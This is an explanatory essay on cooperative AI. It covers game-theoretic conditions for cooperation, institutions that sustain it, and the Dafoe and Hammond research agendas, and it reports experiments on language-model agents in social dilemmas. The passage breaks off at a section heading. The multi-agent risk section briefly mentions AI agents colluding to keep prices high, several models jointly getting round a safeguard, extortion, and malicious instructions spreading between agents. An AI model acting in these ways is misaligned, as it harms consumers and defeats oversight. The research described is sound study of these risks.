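# Cooperative AI and the institutions that make cooperation possible

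## What makes cooperation possible in a society?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people, organisations and machines work together for their joint benefit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a field in its own right. The paper starts from problems of cooperation, which it defines as situations in which agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. An agent here may be a person, a firm, a state or a machine. These problems range in scale from drivers merging on a busy road to governments preparing for a pandemic. The governments would all gain from agreeing to share medical supplies, but each comes under heavy pressure to break the agreement once the crisis arrives.

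To solve cooperation problems, agents need to be able to understand one another, communicate and make commitments that hold. They often need institutions as well. Economists, biologists and political scientists developed much of the theory behind this for people and animals before cooperative AI became a field, and two short inequalities express much of it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation is impossible only when one side's gain is always the other side's loss. If two players have two options each, there are 144 distinct games, considering only how each player ranks the four outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Most of them involve mixed motives, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

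The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two traders in different towns agree to swap goods. Each must choose whether to ship (cooperate) or keep the goods (defect) before seeing what the other has sent. The first number in each cell is the first trader's payoff, and the second is the other trader's.

| | Second trader cooperates | Second trader defects |
|---|---|---|
| First trader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
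| First trader defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second trader ships, the first gets 5 by keeping the goods and 3 by shipping them. If the second ships nothing, the first gets 1 by keeping the goods and 0 by shipping them. Defecting brings more in both cases, so the first trader does not need to guess what the second will do. The same reasoning applies to the second trader, so both keep their goods and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had shipped. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which every agent gains by defecting but all end up worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

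Both traders already know the payoffs, and simply promising to ship doesn't change them, so according to the theory, neither better information nor more talk should help. A binding conditional promise would help. If one trader can commit to ship if and only if the other ships, the other gets 3 by shipping and 1 by not shipping. The difficulty is finding a way to make such a commitment binding.

### Meeting again

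One reason traders may cooperate is that they expect to do business with each other repeatedly. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each trader gives to the next round compared with the present one. This weight depends on how patient the trader is and how likely it is that there will be a next round. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, one in the round after that is worth δ², and so on.

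Now let both traders follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A trader who keeps to the agreement earns 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A trader who cheats today earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

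δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The cheat gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. When the weight on the future, δ, is 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on adds up to 1), so the gain and loss balance. With δ at 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. With δ at 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and cheating 5.4. For any payoffs of this type, the lowest δ at which honesty is worth at least as much as cheating is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, divided by the gap between that cheat's payoff and the payoff when both defect.

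The 0.5 is a minimum, because it assumes the harshest possible response to cheating. Tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, is more forgiving, so it deters cheating less. A trader who cheats once and then returns to honesty gets 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, after which cooperation resumes. With these payoffs, δ must be at least two thirds to make that unattractive. But traders who never forgive will end a good partnership over one parcel lost in the post.

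A high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two traders each expect the other to cheat in every round, cheating is the best choice for both, however patient they are. Dafoe and colleagues observe that moving to a cooperative pattern is often harder than maintaining one, because the parties have no experience of it to rely on. Also, if both traders know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

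### Meeting strangers

In a large town, most people deal with others they may never meet again, so δ for any one pair is close to zero. Yet strangers trade and help each other all the time. Part of the explanation is reputation, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. I help you, and someone else who has heard about it helps me.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built a model of indirect reciprocity without repeated meetings. The model pairs a donor and a recipient at random, and the donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Each player has a score that rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Players follow rules such as "help anyone whose score is at least zero", and at the end of a generation they leave offspring in proportion to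 their payoffs. In one computer run with 100 players, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, players averaged only 2.5 encounters in a lifetime. After 166 generations, every player followed the rule of helping anyone whose score was at least zero.

That run assumed that everybody knew everybody's score. When Nowak and Sigmund relaxed the assumption in a simpler version of the model, they found that reputation can sustain cooperation only if

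q > c/b,

where q is the probability that a player knows another's record. The reason is easy to see in a population of people who help unless they know something bad. Refusing to help saves c. It costs the refuser a later benefit b, but only if the next potential donor has heard about the refusal, which happens with probability q. The expected loss is q times b, and it has to exceed c.

Cooperation requires people to know more of each other's records when a favour costs more relative to its benefit. If a favour costs 0.1 and is worth 1, knowing slightly more than one record in ten is enough. If it costs 4 and is worth 5, people must know more than eight in ten.

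The condition is necessary but not sufficient. People must also interact often enough for a bad record to affect how others treat them, which requires the average number of rounds in a lifetime to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the example where b is ten times c, this threshold is about 1.2 rounds when every record is known, 3 when q is 0.2, and 21 when q is 0.11.

Group size also affects cooperation. In a further set of simulations, about ten onlookers saw each encounter regardless of group size, so the share of the group watching fell from about half in groups of 20 to about a tenth in groups of 100. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

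The reputation condition closely resembles the one for repeated play. When two players each choose whether to give up c so that the other gains b, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual help brings each player b − c, a cheat who receives help gets b, and mutual refusal brings nothing. With those payoffs, the earlier formula for repeated play gives a threshold of c/b, the same as for reputation. In repeated play, the weight a player puts on a future with the same partner has to exceed that threshold, while under reputation it is the chance that a stranger knows your record.

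Nowak and Sigmund themselves noticed that simple scoring penalizes people who punish cheats, because anyone who refuses to help a known cheat loses score. Later theorists therefore distinguish the action rule (whom to help) from the assessment rule (how to judge what others did), as *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* sets out. Under the "leading eight", the eight pairs of rules that have drawn most attention, a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing that standing. Cooperation therefore depends on how people agree to judge each other as well as on what they know about each other. The onlookers who assign reputations may also lack information, but Nakamura and Masuda (2011) note in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that earlier models allowed for this only in donors.

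### Institutions

Shared rules of judgement are an institution in the broad sense used by Dafoe and colleagues. They define an institution as a system of beliefs, norms or rules that sets the "rules of the game" for a group, meaning what each member may do and what follows from it. The definition covers queues as well as parliaments and courts.

They separate conventions from norms by the kind of problem each solves. A convention is a pattern of expectations that lets people coordinate when their interests agree. For example, people who drive on the left want to keep doing so as long as others do, and no one needs to punish a driver who deviates, because that driver already risks a collision. Norms apply in situations with mixed motives, where some people would gain by deviating and the group holds them back with approval and informal sanctions.

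A sanction changes the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the traders belong to a guild whose members shun or shame a cheat, which lowers the cheat's payoff by 3. Cheating an honest partner now brings 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for honesty, and cheating another cheat brings 1 − 3 = −2, less than 0. Honesty is now the better choice in both cases, although the traders are as selfish as before. But if the guild finds out only half the time, the average penalty drops to 1.5. Cheating another cheat still does worse than honesty (1 − 1.5 = −0.5, against 0), but cheating an honest partner brings 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, more than the 3 for honesty, so each trader is again tempted to cheat a partner who ships. The average penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so even a large penalty does little if the group almost never detects cheating.

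Institutions also differ in who runs them. In a decentralised institution, members watch and sanction each other, for example through gossip or boycotts, and no single authority makes and enforces decisions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit in a course on the field, likens this to crowd-sourced punishment, in which people other than the victim can punish the cheater. In a centralised institution, an authority sets the rules and the consequences, as a state does through its laws and police. The distinction is not sharp, and an institution can change from one kind to the other. For example, users of file-sharing networks at first refused to share with people who shared nothing. Engineers can later write the same rule into the software, so that it slows downloads for those who contribute nothing.

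When an authority sets the rules, it can draw on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested agents, each knowing things the authority does not, produce an outcome the authority wants. The usual obstacle is that agents may lie. For example, suppose five households along a road must decide where to dig a shared well, and each wants it near its own door. If the council asks for preferred spots and digs at the average, the household at the far end can pull the well closer by naming a place miles beyond its own house. If the council instead digs at the middle one of the five answers, no household can gain by lying, because it can move the middle answer only by naming a spot on the side opposite its own house, which pushes the well further away. Economists have found similar rules for auctions and other settings in which money can change hands.

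This approach has limits. Kenneth Arrow proved that, in general, no voting rule short of dictatorship can satisfy a handful of reasonable-looking requirements at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises the more practical worry that the designer needs real control over the environment, and whoever has that control may not want to use it for cooperation.

### Fishing grounds and irrigation canals

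Many scholars long assumed that groups sharing a fishery or a pasture would ruin it unless a government took charge or someone divided it into private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career checking this assumption against cases. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she reported that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments do overharvest a shared resource, much as those scholars expected. Letting them talk reduced the overharvesting and raised joint earnings, even though their promises were not binding and, by the reasoning above, talk should have made no difference. Real people act on more than the payoffs in the table, so the two inequalities are better read as describing what cooperation needs when goodwill runs out.

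Field studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world led Ostrom to reject the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. Psych Safety's *Beyond Markets and States*, a summary of her lecture, describes user-run systems as "routinely outperforming" government-run ones. That is a stronger claim than Ostrom's, and her own wording is safer to rely on.

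Inshore fishers at Alanya in Turkey cooperate by taking turns at fishing sites. According to the SES Library, a collection of case studies on shared resources, they meet before the season, and a master fisherman lists everyone who wants to take part and the named sites, which are spaced so that nets do not interfere. The fishers draw lots for their starting sites. From September to January, each moves one site east every day, so they share the good and bad sites. They deposit the agreement with the local gendarme and the mayor. Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to analyse such lotteries as a correlated equilibrium, in which a random signal gives each player an instruction and each does best by following it as long as the others do. On this analysis, the fishers have a reason to keep to the lottery, which is fair and also raises the total expected value of the fishery.

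Institutions that last tend to provide the same few things, starting with a known membership. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* begins with clear boundaries around both the resource and the people entitled to use it. Without those boundaries, a cheat can leave and a newcomer can arrive with no record, so neither δ nor q means much.

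Monitoring takes almost no effort at Alanya, because a fisher who arrives at the day's site will notice if another boat is already there. In the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, also in Turkey, a cooperative holds exclusive legal rights to the fish and patrols the boundaries itself. The SES Library records that its catch has not come near the sustainable limit.

Durable groups also use graduated penalties, according to the Psych Safety summary, which seems to conflict with the algebra, where the harshest penalty deters best. This is probably because people sometimes misread a rule or have a bad year, and a small first penalty warns them without driving out a member the group would rather keep. The summary also lists cheap, local ways to settle conflicts. These help keep records of members' conduct accurate, roughly as monitoring helps keep the conduct itself in line, since a reputation is worth little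 if nobody can establish who was in the wrong.

None of this happens automatically. Fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, not far from Alanya, failed to establish effective rules, and both fishing grounds became severely overcrowded.

### How a technology shifts the conditions

A new technology can change any of the few quantities in the two inequalities. Payoffs are the clearest example. The table shows what the repeated-game formula gives for the traders when one payoff is changed at a time.

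| Change | Cheating a cooperator | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection | Least weight on the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cheating pays less (goods are easier to trace) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Cooperation produces more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Doing without a partner gets easier | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The last row is the least intuitive. The traders have a better fallback, so losing the partner hurts less and cooperation needs a longer future to survive, even though nobody is greedier or has more to gain from cheating than before. A technology that makes people more self-sufficient can weaken their ties while making each of them better off in the meantime.

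Technology can lengthen or shorten relationships. Tools that keep people in touch over distance raise δ, as do tools that let partners deal daily instead of yearly, because the next round is then sooner and more certain. Anything that makes it easier to replace a partner, or to return under a new name, lowers δ. Online marketplaces such as eBay match a seller with a new stranger for every sale, which brings δ for the pair close to zero, but they also publish ratings, which raise q. Cooperation there depends on ratings more than it ever did between two merchants who had known each other for twenty years.

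Ratings help only to the extent that they are accurate. Technology can raise q by spreading records widely, but it can also lower q by making records easy to fake, because a donor who cannot tell a real history from an invented one does not know the history. q also falls when the number of actors grows faster than the number of witnesses, as in the simulated groups of 20, 50 and 100.

Because both conditions are thresholds, damage can go unnoticed for a while. In a community where a favour costs the giver half of what it is worth to the recipient, q must exceed 0.5. If people there know seven records in ten and then lose a quarter of that knowledge, q falls from 0.7 to 0.525. The community still meets the condition, so an observer might report no harm, but the number of rounds needed for cooperation to hold has risen from 6 to 41. Losing a quarter of the remaining knowledge takes q to about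 0.39, where no number of rounds is enough.

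## What did Dafoe and colleagues propose?

Dafoe and colleagues argued in a 2020 report that a new technology can make cooperation easier or harder to sustain, and that the people who build it have some influence over which. They wrote the report for AI researchers at a workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. The following year, several of them made the same case to a wider scientific readership in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground*. They wrote that digital assistants and recommendation algorithms dealt with billions of people every day but still had little understanding of them, and that self-driving cars were novices at coordinating with pedestrians and other cars.

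### Solitary machines and zero-sum games

Dafoe and colleagues traced this weakness to the problems that AI researchers had chosen to study. Most work concerned a single machine acting alone. When researchers did add a second player, it was usually an opponent. The field's best-known results came from chess, go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft, which are all zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A machine can become superhuman at any of them without having a chance to cooperate.

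Researchers like these games because they are tractable. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so designers can train a strong player without knowing whom it will face. They can't do this in most other games. A car that drives perfectly on the left, for example, is dangerous where everyone else drives on the right.

Dafoe and colleagues checked whether the famous results were typical by using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers by the kind of game they studied, then looking at who cited them. In machine learning and in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and reward), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that the keywords are a rough proxy,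 but the gap is probably too wide for mislabelling to explain.

They also thought the work was urgent, because cooperation depends on established vocabularies, norms and protocols, and AI systems deployed in large numbers could make poor ones hard to change.

### Who cooperates, and what AI can add

Dafoe and colleagues defined cooperative AI around one problem, how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, because they feared the name would otherwise be confused with "trustworthy AI" or "beneficial AI". The definition is still broad, and the commentary groups the work into three clusters according to who is cooperating.

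In AI–AI cooperation, machines can exchange far more information than people can, sometimes in codes people cannot read, and learning algorithms often find solutions their designers did not expect. Machines may therefore cooperate in ways that look nothing like ours. AI–human cooperation has different difficulties. The 2020 report describes self-driving cars that performed well among other self-driving cars but struggled with human drivers, who inch forward at an intersection to claim their turn. In human–human cooperation, the AI is part of the surroundings or a tool, such as a translation program that lets two people trade without a common language.

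AI research can contribute tools and agents to any of these clusters. Tools include translation, reputation systems and software for group decisions. AI agents, which act on someone's behalf, need the skills to deal with others. Research can also yield insights that are useful even if nobody builds a product from them, such as a better model of how a social system behaves.

The report also distinguishes an individual's perspective from a planner's. A car maker wants a car that merges well, while a city planner wants traffic to flow and may achieve more by changing the rules of the road than by improving any one car.

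### Four capabilities on the road

Dafoe and colleagues use the self-driving car to show what understanding, communication, commitment and institutions each involve in practice.

A self-driving car needs to understand what others on the road want, believe and can do. A pedestrian walking fast while looking at a phone may not know the car is there, and a driver cutting across several lanes may be desperate to reach an exit. Misunderstanding can do harm even when nobody's interests conflict. If one party is sure to choose a joint plan but the other doesn't know this, the other may stay out of a plan it would happily have joined, and both lose.

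Understanding isn't enough when each party's best choice depends on what the other is about to do. Suppose two cars of different brands could save fuel by driving in a close convoy, and give the choice the payoffs of a game called the Stag Hunt, as they appear in the report. Each car gets 1 if both join, a car that tries alone loses 1.2, and a car that stays out gets 0. If p is the probability that the other car will join, joining is worthwhile only when

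p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1.2 ≥ 0,

which gives p ≥ 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. Two cars that each put the chance at one half will both stay out, although both would prefer the convoy. A simple message fixes this. Once one car announces that it will join and the other believes it, joining is best for both, so the announcer has no reason to back out. But the two brands need a common language first. The same goes for a car that must interpret a police officer's wave, or explain to the queue behind it that it is waiting for somebody to leave a parking space.

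Messages are less effective when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Each would like to announce "I'm going straight", but the other can pretend not to have heard. If one driver can prove that their steering is locked, the other will swerve, because swerving gets them 0.5 and going straight gets them 0.

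Drivers in ordinary traffic often need a subtler commitment than a locked wheel. The driver of car B may be willing to let car A into the lane, but only if A will move on across and not stay there. A driver waiting for a parking space might let the cars behind go past if none of them would take the space. Human drivers can't make such promises binding on the road, but software might be able to. Dafoe and colleagues suggest using tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors as evidence after accidents. Such recordings could also show whether a promise had been kept.

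Institutions affect the whole population of drivers. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a navigation app could find a pattern of routes that leaves drivers better off than when each chooses alone, while still giving each a reason to follow it. Suppose 60 drivers can take either a short road, where the trip takes one minute for each car on it, or a ring road that always takes 60 minutes. If all take the short road, each spends 60 minutes, and nobody gains by switching. If the app sends half of them round the ring road, the average falls to 45 minutes, but each driver on the ring road could save 29 minutes by ignoring the app. Taking turns would share the time fairly but leave that temptation in place, whereas a toll on the short road worth half an hour would remove it. Dafoe and colleagues list congestion pricing among the problems that AI research might help with, along with fair ways to share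 the video that smart cars collect.

### Why aligning each machine is not enough

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, which means making a machine's goals match what the person it serves intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a vertical problem, because the person has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal problems, in which the interests of several people or organisations all count.

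A perfectly aligned machine has no conflict with its owner, so the pair is an extreme case in the study of cooperation. Machines aligned with different people can still conflict with each other. Suppose two self-driving cars are each perfectly aligned with a passenger who is late for work, and both are trying to enter the same gap in traffic. The cars have the same conflict their passengers would have had, and they still need some way to bargain, make credible promises or follow a rule about who goes first.

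Cooperative AI takes each agent's basic preferences as given. This keeps the problem well defined, but the field then relies on others to get those preferences right.

### What the proposal claims about institutions

Dafoe and colleagues expect AI to help design institutions as well as operate within them. They imagine that people would state what a voting system or an auction should achieve, and a learning algorithm would search for rules that achieve it. Such rules could use more information than existing ones. Most voting theory works with rankings or scores, while Polis, an online platform for public consultation, also uses opinions people express in their own words.

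Dafoe and colleagues warn that an institution that a machine has optimised may produce better results but be too complicated for anyone to follow or to prove fair. They ask how much of the attachment to democratic procedures comes from good outcomes and how much from simplicity and transparency. They take growing mistrust of elections in several countries as a sign that transparency matters a great deal, but they don't settle how much performance to give up for it, or who should choose the notion of social welfare that a planner pursues.

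The 2020 report asks for training environments in which cooperation matters and researchers can measure it, but the commentary concedes that the most important cooperation problems may be the hardest to benchmark. The road example shows why. A benchmark scores how well a machine plays a game with fixed rules, such as merging, whereas a city that introduces a toll changes the game. The report cites a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that changing the game is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. If he is right, researchers guided by the available benchmarks will learn more about problems like merging than about more important ones like tolls.

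Dafoe and colleagues report no measurements of what AI was already doing to communities, markets or states. On possible harms, such as collusion, they hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, and they call for research into when this holds.

### From cooperation to multi-agent risk

The Cooperative AI Foundation now funds research in the field, supports doctoral students and runs summer schools. Thore Graepel, a co-author of both founding texts, joined its board in October 2025. The foundation appointed its first chief executive in September 2026.

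In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report with more than 40 authors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues study how groups of AI agents go wrong, whereas Dafoe and colleagues had mostly asked what agents need to cooperate. They distinguish three failure modes. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome between agents with partly opposed goals that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers' pricing programs keep prices high.

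The authors expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems become more capable in general. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents pursue their own goals more effectively.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. Hammond and colleagues say that the list may be incomplete and that its entries overlap.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
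|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may mislead each other | Bargaining breaks down |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group | An error spreads from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices between agents, rewards bad behaviour | Competition favours aggressive agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to each other | The "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010 |
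| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or can make threats too credible | Extortion |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts acquire abilities or goals together that none had alone | Several safe models together get round a safeguard |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new routes for attack | A malicious instruction spreads through a network |

In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model (an AI system trained on text that produces text), to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian conventions. Another model described the traffic scenes to them. Copies without this extra training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, and the models were already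 old, so the result is little guide to how often real cars would fail. It does show that two agents can do worse together because each has learned its own convention well.

Dafoe and colleagues listed collusion among the field's downsides, although Hammond and colleagues later presented their own attention to it as a departure from earlier agendas. Hammond and colleagues differ more in giving greater weight to harm and in drawing on ideas from security and the study of complex systems. They acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems.

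Other researchers have adopted the taxonomy. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many publications, now has an entry on multi-agent risks with the same failure modes and factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven factors in its category for hazards that arise between agents.

Funding has moved in the same direction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities and tendencies that affect whether AI systems cooperate. It favoured work on agents with different objectives and generally excluded work on aligning one agent with one person. It considered coordination between autonomous vehicles, the founding example, narrower than the applications the foundation hoped to support. It preferred work that could matter on a very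 large scale, such as tools to help vast populations make collective decisions or ways to avoid severe conflict involving military AI. The foundation's past grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000.

The sums grew in June 2026, when the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org, in a call for research worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) contrasts the call with a decade of work on making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most current systems are teams of agents controlled by one actor, but agents belonging to different actors are beginning to interact on shared networks. The call offers grants of up to $1 million for research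 on understanding, evaluating and controlling the resulting risks, with decisions due in autumn 2026. Applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they have chosen.

### A new name for multi-agent research?

A sceptic could say that the field is multi-agent research under a more appealing name. Some of the evidence is in the 2020 report. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued for studying mixed motives in 1997, and organised the work along dimensions that Dafoe and colleagues reuse. Multi-agent researchers had been applying mechanism design since the 1990s. And if only 4% of citations in multi-agent research went to games of pure conflict, the complaint about zero-sum games applies much more to machine learning than to multi-agent research.

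Dafoe and colleagues reply that defining a research field is a bet about which conversations will be productive. They are betting that people working on game-playing agents, translation, voting rules and international relations share a problem and would make more progress with a common vocabulary. They add that "cooperative AI" states a purpose, unlike "multi-agent AI", which describes a technique. Cooperative AI also differs in scope because it includes programs that translate between two people, which need not involve a second machine.

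The bet has partly succeeded. Hammond and colleagues include long-standing multi-agent researchers such as Michael Wellman, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and staff of AI companies, and the foundation's rules steer funding away from settings where all agents want the same thing. No one can know whether these people would have worked together without the name. The charge of relabelling is fair for many of the methods but less fair for the choice of problems.

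### Is autonomous AI the wrong aim?

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *How AI Fails Us*. They reject the aim of building autonomous machines that equal or surpass people, which they attribute to the leading AI companies. They argue that human intelligence comes largely from communication, institutions and collective memory, so a machine that thinks on its own is a poor model of it. They also think that measuring machines against people leads developers to replace workers at existing tasks instead of creating new ones. Video calls, for example, are among the most effective means of communication, yet they imitate no particular human ability. Finally, they argue that prizing autonomy encourages companies to put large amounts of capital under the control of a few engineers.

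Their economic evidence is indirect. They cite an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality over recent decades, but acknowledge that this automation did not rely on what people now call AI. Their argument about what to measure is stronger and doesn't depend on that estimate.

Much of *How AI Fails Us* is compatible with cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues also criticize solitary machines, and their tools for human cooperation are close to what Siddarth and colleagues recommend. In a footnote, Siddarth and colleagues suggest that growing interest in cooperative AI, among other fields, "may mitigate the most glaring harms". They thank Dafoe and Audrey Tang for comments. Tang helped lead the Taiwanese digital democracy work that Siddarth and colleagues admire, and joined the foundation's board in 2025.

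Dafoe and colleagues expect cooperation to move partly from people to the machines that represent them, and want those machines to be good at it. Hammond and colleagues defend work on agents more cautiously. They do not necessarily advocate building advanced agents, but expect that others will. Since companies are already deploying agents, this is a good reason to study the risks of their interactions, but a weaker reason to neglect alternatives such as tools that help people cooperate directly. The 2026 call is devoted to ecosystems of agents and has no separate strand for such tools. The research may also speed up the shift it prepares for, because agents that work well together are more attractive to buy.

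## Which institutions make AI agents cooperate?

AI agents that work for different people can inherit those people's conflicts. Researchers have begun to test whether the institutions that help people cooperate also help AI agents do so. They have language models play simple games, first without an institution and then with one.

### What models do on their own

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity, so five agents who take 10 tons each can keep fishing a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture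 and a polluted river.

Most of the models failed to keep the resource going for the full 12 months in any run. GPT-4o, the best of them, managed it in 53% of runs. That fell to 33% when the experimenters added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21%, and telling each agent what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount also helped. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they could not work out the long-run effects of their catches.

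Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning made models less cooperative in one-off games, whereas that diagnosis suggests better reasoning would help. In one game, four players can each put points into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally, so a player gets back only half of each point they put in. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered straight away and in 33% when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning, and the table shows how often each cooperated in 100 one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas.

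| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

The pattern has exceptions at both ends. DeepSeek's model hardly cooperated even without reasoning, and Anthropic's went on cooperating with it.

The two studies can be reconciled because their agents face different incentives. An agent that overfishes in GovSim suffers for it within a few months, so one that thinks ahead has reason to fish less. In a one-off dilemma there are no later months, and an agent that thinks it through will see that defecting leaves it better off.

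Reasoning did not improve cooperation in repeated play either. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

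*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents choose an institution in a similar contribution game. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Agents running on Llama 3.3, a model without built-in reasoning, almost always joined and contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. Agents running on o1-mini joined 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. One version of the reasoning model o3-mini contributed only 11, even though it joined every time. Agents on every model rewarded more often than they punished, while people did the opposite.

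By 2026 the difference between the two kinds of model had largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models almost always defect in one-off dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the experimenters had told each model to maximise its own points, which makes defection the correct answer in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had given their agents no such goal. The comparison therefore can't establish that models have become more selfish. Still, an agent whose owner has told it to get the best deal is likely to be in the same position as the models in *CoopEval*, so designers can't count on its goodwill.

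### Four mechanisms and four games

Tewolde and colleagues built their benchmark to compare cooperation mechanisms, which are rule changes that make cooperation worthwhile without changing the agents' goals. They kept the models and games the same and varied only the mechanism. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

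Two of the games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player version of the contribution game. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If both ask for $5, both earn $5, but either could earn $6 by asking for $4 instead. The same incentive to undercut exists at each lower price and leads them down to $2. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over a further $4 to a partner whose business quadruples the money, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds.

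Tewolde and colleagues added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same agents play again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. By the formula for repeated play, their Prisoner's Dilemma needs a δ of only 0.5.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but see a partner's recent actions. In a fuller version, they also see what the partner's former partners had done, and so on back.
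- **Mediation.** A third party announces in advance how it will play for anyone who delegates to it. A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too.
- **Contracts.** The agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

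The agents draft the mediators and contracts themselves, then vote to select one.

### A contract for the two traders

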